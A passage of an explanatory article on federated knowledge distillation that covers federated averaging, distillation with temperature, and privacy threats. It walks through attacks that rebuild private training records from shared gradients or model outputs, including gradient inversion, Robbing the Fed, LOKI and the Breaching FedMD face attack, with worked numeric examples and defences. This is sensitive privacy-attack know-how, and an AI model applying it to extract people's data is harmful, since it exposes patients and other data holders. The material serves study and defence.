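# Federated knowledge distillation on synthetic inputs: sharing model outputs instead of weights

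## Federated learning, distillation and what a curious server can see

Federated knowledge distillation lets several parties train a machine-learning model together without sharing their data or their own models. Each party runs its model on a common set of inputs and sends out only the outputs. Another model, called the student, then learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A program can generate the inputs, so they need not come from real records, and in some systems they are random numbers. The method combines the older methods of federated learning and knowledge distillation, and it inherits strengths and weaknesses from both.

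### Averaging weights

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with several holders, called clients. The clients send a server information about their models, but never the data, and the server combines what it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the photos people take and the words they type are good training data but too private to copy to a data centre. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has since trained models for its Android keyboard this way, and that Apple has done the same for Siri's speech recognition. The paper's other examples are hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors.

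The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, meaning its parameters or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each client $k$ goes on training with its own $n_k$ records for a few passes and sends back the weights it ends up with. The server averages them, giving more say to clients with more records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\; w_{t+1}^{k}$$

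Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$. The average goes out as the starting model of the next round.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on 600 images each. Their average performed badly when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. A common starting point is therefore part of the method, and some schemes that share only outputs need one too.

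Federated averaging has three drawbacks that led people to send model outputs instead. The first is that traffic grows with the model, since each chosen client uploads every parameter in every round. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 MB/s or less and treated computation as almost negligible by comparison. Even so, their million-parameter image classifier took 2,000 rounds to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photos in ten classes. With a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, each client uploads about 200 times, sending about 800 MB in total at four bytes per parameter.

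All clients must also train networks with the same architecture, because the server can only average weights that play the same role in each network. A clinic with one old computer and a hospital with a rack of servers therefore have to train networks of the same size. Mora, Tenison and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, add that the server has to know the architecture, which a company may not want to reveal.

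The remaining problem is that averaging can work poorly when clients' data differ. Each client trains the model to fit its own data, and the average of the resulting models may suit none of them. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients only two of the ten handwritten digits, their network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 when they shuffled the digits first. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) reported accuracy losses of up to about 55% on highly skewed data. Differences are not always harmful, though. On lines from Shakespeare, training took 41 rounds with the text split by speaking role, against 192 with a shuffled split. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) found that, of the kinds of difference it tested, a skewed mix of labels did the most harm, with the worst results when each client had only one class. Differences in the amount of data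 had little effect on federated averaging.

### Learning from outputs

Knowledge distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large, slow model, or a group of models, into a small one. They noticed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers are informative. For example, it may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than the one it gives to a carrot.

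The trouble is that these chances are so small that a student barely registers them. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature $T$ first:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose the teacher is nearly sure that an image is a 2, and assigns a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. At $T=20$ the 3 gets about half the probability of the 2, and the 7 gets about a third. The order is unchanged, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

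The student usually trains on a mixture of two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p_S^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, p_S^{(T)}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy penalty for missing the true label $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Gradients from the soft part shrink as $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the balance. If the inputs have no true labels, as is normal with random inputs, only the KL term remains. At very high temperatures, distillation reduces to matching the logits by squared error, up to a constant added to all of them. At lower temperatures, the student mostly ignores the very negative logits, which can help because ordinary training hardly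 constrains them and they may be mostly noise.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. The small network made 74 when trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature $T=20$. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for the transfer. The small network misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, mostly because its bias for that class was too low, and raising the bias cut those errors to 14. A teacher's outputs on some images therefore carry information about others. This makes distillation on artificial inputs plausible, but it is also a reason to worry about what else the outputs reveal.

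### Sending outputs instead of weights

The federated form replaces the weights in each client's message with predictions. All parties hold the same $M$ proxy inputs, which may be public, generated or random. Each client trains on its private data, runs its model on the proxy inputs and sends the results. In the notation of Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, a review of 51 such systems, the server then forms an average for each input $x_i$,

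$$\bar p(x_i) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x_i), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

and this average serves as the teacher. Either the server trains a student of its own on it, or it sends the average back and every client trains its own model towards it, as in FedMD, an early system that uses public data. The clients' networks can differ in size and design as long as they answer in the same classes.

A client sends $M \times C$ numbers, where $M$ is the number of proxy inputs and $C$ the number of classes, instead of the network's $d$ parameters. With 5,000 proxy inputs, 10 classes and a network of 11 million parameters, the client sends 50,000 numbers, 220 times fewer than if it sent the parameters. At four bytes each, that is 0.2 MB instead of 44 MB, which takes a fifth of a second instead of 44 seconds on McMahan and colleagues' 1 MB/s link. The clients also have to receive the inputs, and 5,000 small colour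 photos take up about 15 MB. Random inputs avoid this download because both sides can generate them from a shared seed.

That arithmetic covers one round and leaves accuracy out. Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, measured both over whole training runs with 20 clients:

| CIFAR-10, 20 clients | Total upload | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 14.99 GiB | about 66% |
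| FedMD, public inputs | 0.003 GiB | 40% |
| Logits on random inputs | 0.11 GiB | 56% |

The upload savings can be much larger than in the worked example, but accuracy does fall. The savings depend on what the clients would otherwise have sent. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photos, Fenoglio and colleagues trained only the last part of a ready-made network. That left few weights to average, so random inputs cut the upload by a factor of only 7.5.

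The traffic advantage can disappear when there are many classes. A model that predicts the next word from a list of 10,000 gives 10,000 numbers for every word position. McMahan and colleagues' next-word model had just under 5 million parameters, so full predictions at 500 positions would contain more numbers than the model. The language-model version of Fenoglio and colleagues' scheme sends generated text instead. Claims about traffic deserve some caution, because Freire and colleagues found that 38 of the 51 studies they reviewed assert a saving and only 9 report bytes.

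### Who might spy, and on what

Federated learning keeps raw data on the clients, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that the plain version has no formal privacy guarantee. The survey distinguishes a semi-honest server, which it calls honest-but-curious and which follows the protocol but studies every message it receives, from a malicious server, which also tampers with the training. Clients can also spy, either passively or by sending doctored messages. In federated averaging, each chosen client receives the full model in every round, whereas in distillation it may see only averaged outputs.

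"Semi-honest" servers can have quite different amounts of power. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) describes attacks in which the server chooses which public inputs the clients answer. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that cannot choose the inputs and doesn't know the client's architecture. The difference matters because a server that picks the inputs can pick revealing ones. Generating random inputs from an agreed seed should prevent this, provided the clients check that the inputs they answer came from that seed.

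Attacks on these systems go after four things.

- A training input: the photo or the sentence itself. Gradient inversion, which rebuilds inputs from a shared gradient or weight update, is the best-known example.
- Membership of a record: whether a given person's record was in a client's training data. If the client is a cancer clinic, membership is close to a diagnosis. Such attacks work because models tend to be more confident on records they trained on.
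- A client's mix of labels: the fraction of its records in each class. For a hospital this is the mix of diagnoses, and for a shop it may be the mix of sales.
- A working copy of a client's model: another model that behaves the same way. Wan and colleagues measure success by the copy's accuracy on the client's private data. The copy may be valuable in itself, and it gives the spy something on which to run further attacks.

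The following sections compare systems by which of these four they expose, and a system can hide one well and another badly. Many older attacks needed the client's weights or gradients, so they don't work on a client that sends only outputs. The client's mix of labels is still hard to hide. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images with too many cats and trucks, then showed it photos of horses. On average it gave "horse" a probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07, so the surplus classes affected its predictions even for images of something else. For their attack, the server only has to pick proxy inputs spread evenly over the classes, average the target client's probabilities over them, and take the result as that client's mix of labels. It repeats this over several rounds to reduce noise.

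Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents the server from seeing individual messages by revealing only the sum of what the clients send. Distillation can work with just a weighted average of the clients' outputs, so secure aggregation should be compatible with it and would block attacks that single out one client's outputs. Google has taken another approach, described by Daly and colleagues, in which phones upload encrypted training data that only published programs inside secure server hardware can decrypt. So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way. The 2019 survey had argued against sending raw examples to such hardware because a hardware failure would expose far more than if the phones had sent gradients. By the same reasoning, sending outputs is attractive because they would expose less if every other protection failed.

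None of this puts a limit on what the released numbers reveal. Differential privacy does. Take a randomised procedure $A$ that turns a dataset into something released, for instance a client's outputs with noise added. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

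This means that adding or removing one person's record can't make any result much more likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 10% more likely, with $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 2.7 times as likely, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ it is nearly 3,000 times, which formally rules out very little. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. A stronger version lets $D$ and $D'$ differ in all the records of one client. Clients have to trust the server if it adds the noise. They can avoid this by adding noise themselves before sending, but that reduces accuracy more. Only 4 of the 51 systems that Freire and colleagues reviewed used differential privacy formally, with stated values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 10.

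## What a shared gradient reveals about the training data

In federated averaging, each client computes its update from its private records, and the server can sometimes reconstruct those records from the update. This leak is the main privacy argument for sending model outputs instead.

Clients build their updates from gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the training loss changes as that weight changes, and training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its gradient. In FedSGD, the simplest form of federated learning, a client computes the gradient for one batch of records and sends it. In federated averaging, the client takes many steps and then sends its new weights. The server can subtract the weights it originally sent to get the sum of the steps.

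### Recovering a record by division

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input value. One unit multiplies the inputs $x_j$ by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and gets $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$. The loss $L$ depends on this unit's weights and bias only through $z$. Write $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$ for the unit's error. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \delta\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial L/\partial w_j}{\partial L/\partial b}.$$

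Suppose a private record has two values, 0.2 and 0.9, and the error at a unit that takes the record as input is 0.5. The unit's weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.45, and its bias gradient is 0.5. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the record, 0.2 and 0.9. It doesn't need to know the label, the loss function or the weights, and it can use any such unit with a nonzero error.

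*SSGD* (2020) credits this single-unit argument to Phong and colleagues. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extended it to deeper networks. If a layer with a bias has only fully connected layers before it, the server can recover that layer's input, use the weights to work out the errors one layer further back, and continue until it reaches the original record. This works regardless of what comes after that layer.

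Image networks usually start with convolutional layers and have fully connected layers only at the end. Dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradients by its bias gradient then gives the server the features that reached the end of the network, not the picture itself. The gradient also reveals the label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the bias gradient of output unit $i$ is its error, $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The error is negative only for the true class. If the network predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the errors are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the label of a single record always leaks in this way, and in a hospital the label may be the diagnosis.

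### Why a batch gives a mixture

Clients normally average the gradient over a batch of records, and then the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, x_{i}}{\sum_i \delta_i},$$

a weighted mixture of all the records. Add to the example a second record with values 0.8 and 0.3 and error 0.25. The server now gets 0.4 and 0.7, which matches neither record. If the second error is −0.25, it gets −0.4 and 1.5, and if these are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 they aren't even possible values.

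Some units still reveal a single record. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever $z$ is negative. A record that leaves a unit at zero also has zero error there, so it adds nothing to that unit's gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, note that a unit activated by only one record therefore reveals that record exactly. A malicious server can cause this with an attack called Robbing the Fed, which adds a layer to the front of the network with units that activate at different levels of image brightness. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring units leaves only the images whose brightness falls between the two levels, often just one. With 1,000 such units, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images exactly from a batch of 64. However, clients can spot the extra layer if they inspect the model.

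*SPEAR* (2024) showed that a semi-honest server, which can't insert anything, can still separate a batch exactly, which had seemed impossible for some time. Each of a layer's many units gives a different mixture of the same $b$ records. In matrix form the layer's weight gradient is $E X^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the records and $E$ holds every unit's error on every record. The server can factor this product, but only up to an unknown $b \times b$ matrix $Q$. It can recover $Q$ because ReLU makes about half the entries of $E$ zero. If the server finds $b-1$ units that all have zero error on the same record, those units generally determine one column of $Q$. The attack samples units at random, and for a given record the chance that a sample works is about 1 in $2^{b-1}$, which is 1 in 128 for a batch of 8 but 1 in 500 million for a batch of 30. *SPEAR++* (2025) scales the attack up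 with dictionary learning, a method for splitting data into sparse parts.

Attacks have since succeeded on much larger batches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, borrowed from erasure-correcting codes, which rebuild lost data from mixtures of packets. A decoder for such codes can read a packet that arrives alone, then subtract it from the mixtures that contain it to expose the next one. Their passive attacker, who only observes an honestly trained network, recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with the labels. An attacker who can tamper with the model recovers more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred. Attacks that exploit these mixtures may not need the exact batch size. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*,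 found that a moderate overestimate generally did no harm. Batching is therefore weak protection for a client that sends the gradient of a single step, at least when a fully connected layer receives the raw record.

### Searching for an input that fits

If the network starts with convolutional layers, the server can guess. It knows the weights, so it can compute the gradient that any guessed image would produce and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the one it received. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, did this by starting from a random image $x'$ and a random label $y'$ and minimising

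$$\big\|\nabla_W L(x', y') - \nabla_W L(x, y)\big\|^2$$

by gradient descent on $x'$ and $y'$, with the weights $W$ held fixed. The recovered pictures were almost identical to the originals, including photos of faces. The same search worked on sentences given to the language model BERT. It looks for the vectors that represent the words and then takes the nearest word to each. After 30 iterations it had nearly reproduced three sentences from a conference website.

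The conditions favoured the attack. All the networks had random weights, and for the image experiments Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones. Batches made the search harder, because $N$ records match the shared gradient equally well in any of $N!$ orders. The largest batch they used had 8 records.

Geiping and colleagues got the attack to work on ordinary trained networks by matching only the direction of the gradient. They argued that the gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has come, while its direction carries information about the image. They also added a penalty for noisy-looking pictures. On a trained ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, their method raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher is better) of reconstructed CIFAR-10 images from the older method's 6.9 dB to 14 dB. Typical pixel error fell from about 45% of the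 full brightness range to about 20%, which is still crude, but the images were recognisable. From a gradient averaged over 100 images, they could still make out a few of the images, but most were lost. They also reconstructed one image after 100 local training steps with no loss of quality. They concluded that averaging over images or steps doesn't protect privacy.

### Realistic clients

Later evaluations mostly contradict that conclusion for images. A real client has hundreds or thousands of records and takes many steps on different batches, usually starting from a partly trained network. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied these conditions one at a time. It scored reconstructions by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four CIFAR-10 images, the basic attack scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and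 0.252 after eight. The server sees only the total change in the weights. If it treats that change as one gradient, every step after the first adds error, because the client computed that step at different weights. Geiping and colleagues' 100 steps probably degraded the reconstruction so little because they used one image and a very small learning rate, so the weights hardly moved.

Knowing the client's settings helps the server less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues gave the server the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data so that it could simulate the client's training. Across nine settings on CIFAR-100, the reconstructions scored between 11.5 and 15.2 dB with the simulation and between 10.5 and 11.6 dB without it. Bigger networks also made the attack harder. One image passed through a ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 passed through the smaller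 ResNet-18. Four images with the same label were much harder to separate than four with different labels (14 dB against 22 dB), because images with the same label have nearly the same gradients.

Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found the risk concentrated in the early rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, reconstruction quality stayed below 10 dB after about round 15. The attack also misses some of the details people care about most. Its reconstructions of clocks showed the outline but the wrong time.

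*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested a semi-honest server under the easiest conditions possible, with one image, one step and a known label. Of five modern ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced even that to noise. A ResNet-18 leaked when it normalised its signals before each convolution, but not when it normalised them afterwards. Normalising with statistics of the current input seems to hinder the attacker, since the resistant ResNet-18 became vulnerable when the client used fixed statistics instead.

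Valadi and colleagues acknowledge limits to these negative results. They tested one target image per setting and did not test attackers who have a generator trained on similar images. They also warn that common medical-imaging networks, which are small and take low-resolution input, resemble the ones that leaked. This matters because hospitals are the standard example of who needs federated learning. In one Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded in 2023 that the local weights might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. That model used tables of patient data, which the image experiments do not cover.

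Newer attacks also work better when clients take several local steps. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tests an attack on image models where clients train only a small set of added parameters, a common way to reduce traffic. Each client had 16 images and took two to eight steps, and one version of the attack worked better with more steps. Text may be more exposed than images. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier text attacks on long sequences and larger batches, where those attacks were too slow or mixed up the sentences. Passive gradient inversion looks unlikely to work well on large image models that train for many steps, but this conclusion may not hold for small models, single-step gradients or text.

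### Hiding one client in a sum

Clients that share gradients can still hide their individual updates with secure aggregation. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to send 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4 for some weight. The first and second agree on 7, the first and third on −2, and the second and third on 5. The first sends $0.3 + 7 - 2 = 5.3$, the second sends $-0.1 - 7 + 5 = -2.1$, and the third sends $0.4 + 2 - 5 = -2.6$. The server adds these and gets 0.6, the correct sum, but each message alone looks random. The real protocol does this for every weight, using whole-number arithmetic that makes each message uniformly random, and can remove the random numbers left uncancelled when a client drops out.

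Secure aggregation hides each client's gradient and reveals only the sum, but that sum is still the gradient of one very large batch and can leak training data. If 100 clients each use 10 records, the attacker has to untangle 1,000, which is usually much harder. Aggregation also hides which client a recovered record came from. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) predicted that secure aggregation would stop eavesdropping attacks completely. However, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on text that needs only the combined update, so hiding the individual updates wouldn't stop it. The attacker is another client, who recovers some sentences exactly, subtracts their contribution from the total, and searches again in what remains. The attack recovered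 up to 80.2% of the sentences with no false ones, even when the batch had four times as many word pieces as the model's internal vectors have dimensions.

A malicious server can also defeat secure aggregation. In the LOKI attack, the server sends each client a slightly different model, built so that each client's contribution lands in a separate part of the sum. Secure aggregation still computes the sum correctly, but it no longer hides the individual contributions. Clients can defend against this by checking the models they receive.

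### Clipping and adding noise

Differential privacy limits what even the sum reveals, and in federated averaging it takes two steps. Each client first scales down its update $\Delta_k$ if it is longer than a fixed length $C$, and then someone adds random Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

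Clipping prevents any client from changing the sum by more than $C$, so noise on the scale of $C$ can hide whether any one client took part. With secure aggregation, each client can add a small share of the noise before masking. The server then sees only the noisy sum, and clients don't have to trust it to add the noise.

The same privacy protection degrades training much more when there are few clients. The noise in the average update has a length of about $\sigma C \sqrt{d}/n$, where $n$ is the number of clients, $d$ is the number of weights and $C$ is the maximum length of a client's update. For a model with a million weights and $\sigma = 1$, the noise is a tenth as long as the longest possible average update with 10,000 phones, and 100 times as long with 10 hospitals. Some signal still survives because the noise points in a new random direction each round.

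Zhu and colleagues measured what it costs to stop their own attack by adding Gaussian noise to the gradients:

| Variance of the noise | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes, with visible flaws |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | No |

Adding enough noise to protect the training data lowered accuracy by 31 points, while noise that had little effect on accuracy did not protect the data. These tests added noise without clipping the gradients, so the results carry no formal privacy guarantee.

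Du and colleagues found ways to block attacks on realistic clients with less loss of accuracy. Rounding each number in the update to 2 bits stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. Clipping alone did almost nothing. But these defences come with no guarantee, so they have only been shown to work against the attacks tried so far. In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on similar data to turn gradients back into inputs, and it broke defences that had looked effective, including gradient compression. This attack requires suitable data, which a server may not have.

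### When the server gets only outputs

Gradient matching requires the client's weights, to compute the gradient that a guessed record would produce, and the client's real gradient, to compare it with. A client that sends only outputs on proxy inputs gives the server neither. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the lack of model access alone makes such attacks rather difficult. Wan and colleagues warn that the server could train a copy of the client's model from its logits, but the copy would replace only the weights, and the server would still lack the gradient of the private batch.

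The client also never sends an output for a private record. Its records affect the message only through the weights they helped to train. In a simple enough model, this does not protect the records. If the single unit from before starts with all weights and the bias at zero and trains for one step, with a learning rate of 1, on the record (0.2, 0.9) with error 0.5, its weights become −0.1 and −0.45 and its bias −0.5. On the proxy inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it now outputs −0.5, −0.6 and −0.95. Subtracting the first output from the other two gives −0.1 and −0.45, and dividing these by the first output, −0.5, gives 0.2 and 0.9, which is the private record.

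This calculation breaks down in practice because a client trains a deep network on many records for many steps, so its outputs depend on all of the records at once in a complicated way. The server may not know the starting weights either, though it does in schemes where everyone starts from the same ones. The client most at risk would be one with a handful of records that takes only a few steps from known starting weights. Even without an exact calculation, an attacker can search for images that fit the outputs. One attack on FedMD reconstructs images typical of a client's classes when the public data are similar enough to the private data.

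## FedMD: predictions on public data, and an attack that rebuilds private images

FedMD is the standard example of federated learning in which clients send only model outputs. Many later systems change one or two of its steps, usually to fix a weakness. Although clients send only predictions on public data, researchers have used those predictions to rebuild pictures of people in the clients' private photos.

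*FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) is meant for small groups of institutions rather than millions of phones. A typical US hospital may have only a few dozen scans of a particular disease, so it has good reason to learn from other hospitals. But each hospital may need a model that meets its own specifications, and may not want to show the others how it works. Federated averaging doesn't let hospitals use different, private designs because every participant has to train the same network. FedMD only requires the participants to have a public dataset and a list of classes in common.

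### How a round works

Before exchanging anything, each party trains its own network on the labelled public data until it stops improving, and then on its private records. After that, the parties repeat four steps:

1. Each party runs its network on the public inputs and sends the class scores to the server.
2. The server averages the parties' scores for each input and sends the averages back.
3. Each party trains its network to produce the average scores on the public inputs. Li and Wang call this step "digest".
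4. Each party trains for a few more passes on its private records, a step they call "revisit".

For example, if three hospitals' networks give a public scan scores of 3, 1 and 2 for "tumour", the average is 2. The first hospital then trains its network to lower its score for that scan, and the second trains its network to raise it. In this way, the hospitals learn from each other's patients without seeing their scans.

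Step 4 keeps each network good at its own party's task, since step 3 alone would pull all the networks towards the average. Step 4 also puts private information into the next round's messages. Shi and colleagues point out that training on private data in every round makes the networks memorise more of it, which helps the server infer membership and clients' label mix in the attacks they study.

The parties send raw logits, and Li and Wang didn't expect probabilities to work much differently. To limit traffic, the server randomly picks 5,000 public inputs each round. It can give some parties less weight in the average. When Li and Wang added some much weaker networks and weighted them equally, accuracy fell for the whole group, and it recovered when they reduced those networks' weight.

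### What FedMD achieved

Li and Wang tested FedMD with ten parties, each with a different small convolutional network. In one experiment, the public data were handwritten digits and the private data were handwritten letters. In another, the public data were CIFAR-10 photos, and each party had three private photos from each of six classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. A harder version gave each party only one kind of animal or object from each broader group and tested it on the other kinds. For example, a party whose only large carnivores were wolves had to classify lions as large carnivores, which it could learn only from the other parties.

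On average, the networks gained 20% in test accuracy over what each party achieved alone, and most finished a few percent below what they would have reached with the parties' private data pooled. Training on pooled data gave 78–85% accuracy on the easier photo task and 48–59% on the harder one. On the harder task, the simplest network consistently did better with FedMD than with pooled data, and Li and Wang did not determine why.

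These conditions favoured FedMD. In the easier photo task, each party had only 18 private photos, so it had a lot to gain from the others, and the public photos looked much like the private ones. FedMD has done less well in later comparisons, and in a test by Fenoglio and colleagues it fell far behind federated averaging. Mora and colleagues report that systems of this kind usually end up less accurate than federated averaging, but more accurate than clients training alone. Li and Wang ran no privacy attacks, so their paper doesn't measure how much the scores reveal.

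### Averages per class, and distillation on the server

A year before FedMD, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, found a way to distil without any public data. Ordinary distillation compares teacher and student on the same input, which is a problem when every device has different private inputs. Jeong and colleagues compared them on the same class instead. Each device $j$ records its model's outputs on its own training images and averages them for each class $\ell$, giving a vector $\bar F_\ell^{(j)}$. The server collects these vectors from all $M$ devices and sends device $i$ the average of the others:

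$$\hat F_\ell^{(i)} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \bar F_\ell^{(j)}$$

When device $i$ next trains on an image of a 3, it adds a penalty for differing from the other devices' average output on their 3s.

With ten classes, each device uploads only 100 numbers per round. Over 16 rounds, each device sent and received about 13 kB in total, compared with 154 MB for federated averaging. But when each of ten devices had only five examples of three of the handwritten digits, accuracy was 75%, compared with 91% for federated averaging. To close the gap, Jeong and colleagues had each device upload a few real images of its scarce digits, and the server used them to train an image generator for all the devices. This raised accuracy to 86% and traffic to 6 MB. However, uploading the images gives the server private data, which federated learning is supposed to avoid, and reveals which classes are scarce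 on a device. To hide those classes, Jeong and colleagues suggested also uploading some images of other classes.

Even without those uploads, the class averages carry a privacy risk that FedMD's messages don't. Devices compute the averages on private records, while FedMD clients send only outputs on public inputs. If a client has a single record of some rare class, its average for that class is its model's output on that record, averaged over a few training steps.

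*Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduces FedDF, which moves distillation to the server and has clients upload their full weights. The server averages the weights as usual, then runs every client's model on unlabelled images, averages their logits, and trains the averaged model to match them. On very unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, with 8 of 20 clients participating per round, FedDF reached 75% accuracy in 39 rounds, while federated averaging needed 325. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points when Lin and colleagues started distillation from the previous round's model instead of the averaged one.

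FedDF protects privacy no better than federated averaging. Its basic scheme is worse in one respect, because it cannot use secure aggregation to hide individual clients' weights. The server needs each client's model separately to compute its logits. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging models can leak private data, and suggest that clients could instead exchange logits on random inputs generated from a shared seed. They didn't pursue this, and their own results were discouraging. Distillation worked well on photos from other datasets and on pictures from a ready-made image generator, but accuracy dropped abruptly on random noise.

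### The trouble with public data

FedMD needs a labeled public dataset that resembles the private data, and often none exists. Freire and colleagues give rare-disease diagnosis, faults in industrial machines and proprietary network traffic as examples. Even if suitable data exist, sharing them may be illegal, since a dataset that is lawful in one country can break another's rules on where data may be stored. General-purpose datasets are easier to get, but distillation works less well the more their inputs differ from the private ones.

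Lin and colleagues add that choosing good public data for FedMD may require prior knowledge of the clients' private data. For example, a group of hospitals that picks public scans of one type of cancer reveals something about its patients. The public data also add work for the clients. Mora and colleagues mention a system in which each client distils on 80,000 public examples before training on its own data.

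In Freire and colleagues' review, 71% of the methods that address this problem generate their inputs or reconstruct them from a trained model. Most do so because no suitable public data exist, but using public data that closely resemble the private data can also put privacy at risk.

### Why two models' outputs reveal private images

*Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) describes an attack on FedMD in a face-recognition task, where each class is a person. The clients held private photos of 200 people. The public data contained ordinary photos of other people, plus less sensitive photos of everyone, including the 200 targets. In the LFW dataset, the less sensitive photos had face masks added by software. In LAG, they showed celebrities when they were young, while the private photos showed them as adults. In FaceScrub, they were blurred. The server tried to find out what each target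 looked like unmasked, as an adult or in focus.

The server in this attack sees each client's logits on the public photos, but not its weights, gradients or architecture. It also trains a model of its own on the public data. Takahashi and colleagues call the server malicious in some places and honest-but-curious in others. Honest-but-curious fits better, because the server doesn't have to change any message to attack FedMD. It can do the extra work on its own machines, where the clients couldn't notice it.

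The attack uses a difference in confidence between the server's model and the client's. Suppose the public data show one target, Anna, only in a mask. The server's model has learned to recognise her masked face, while her client's model has also trained on her uncovered face. Both models should recognise a masked photo of Anna. On an unmasked photo, the client's model would give her a high probability, while the server's model would spread its probability over many people. Takahashi and colleagues found that, on the private photos, the clients' models were consistently more confident than the server's.

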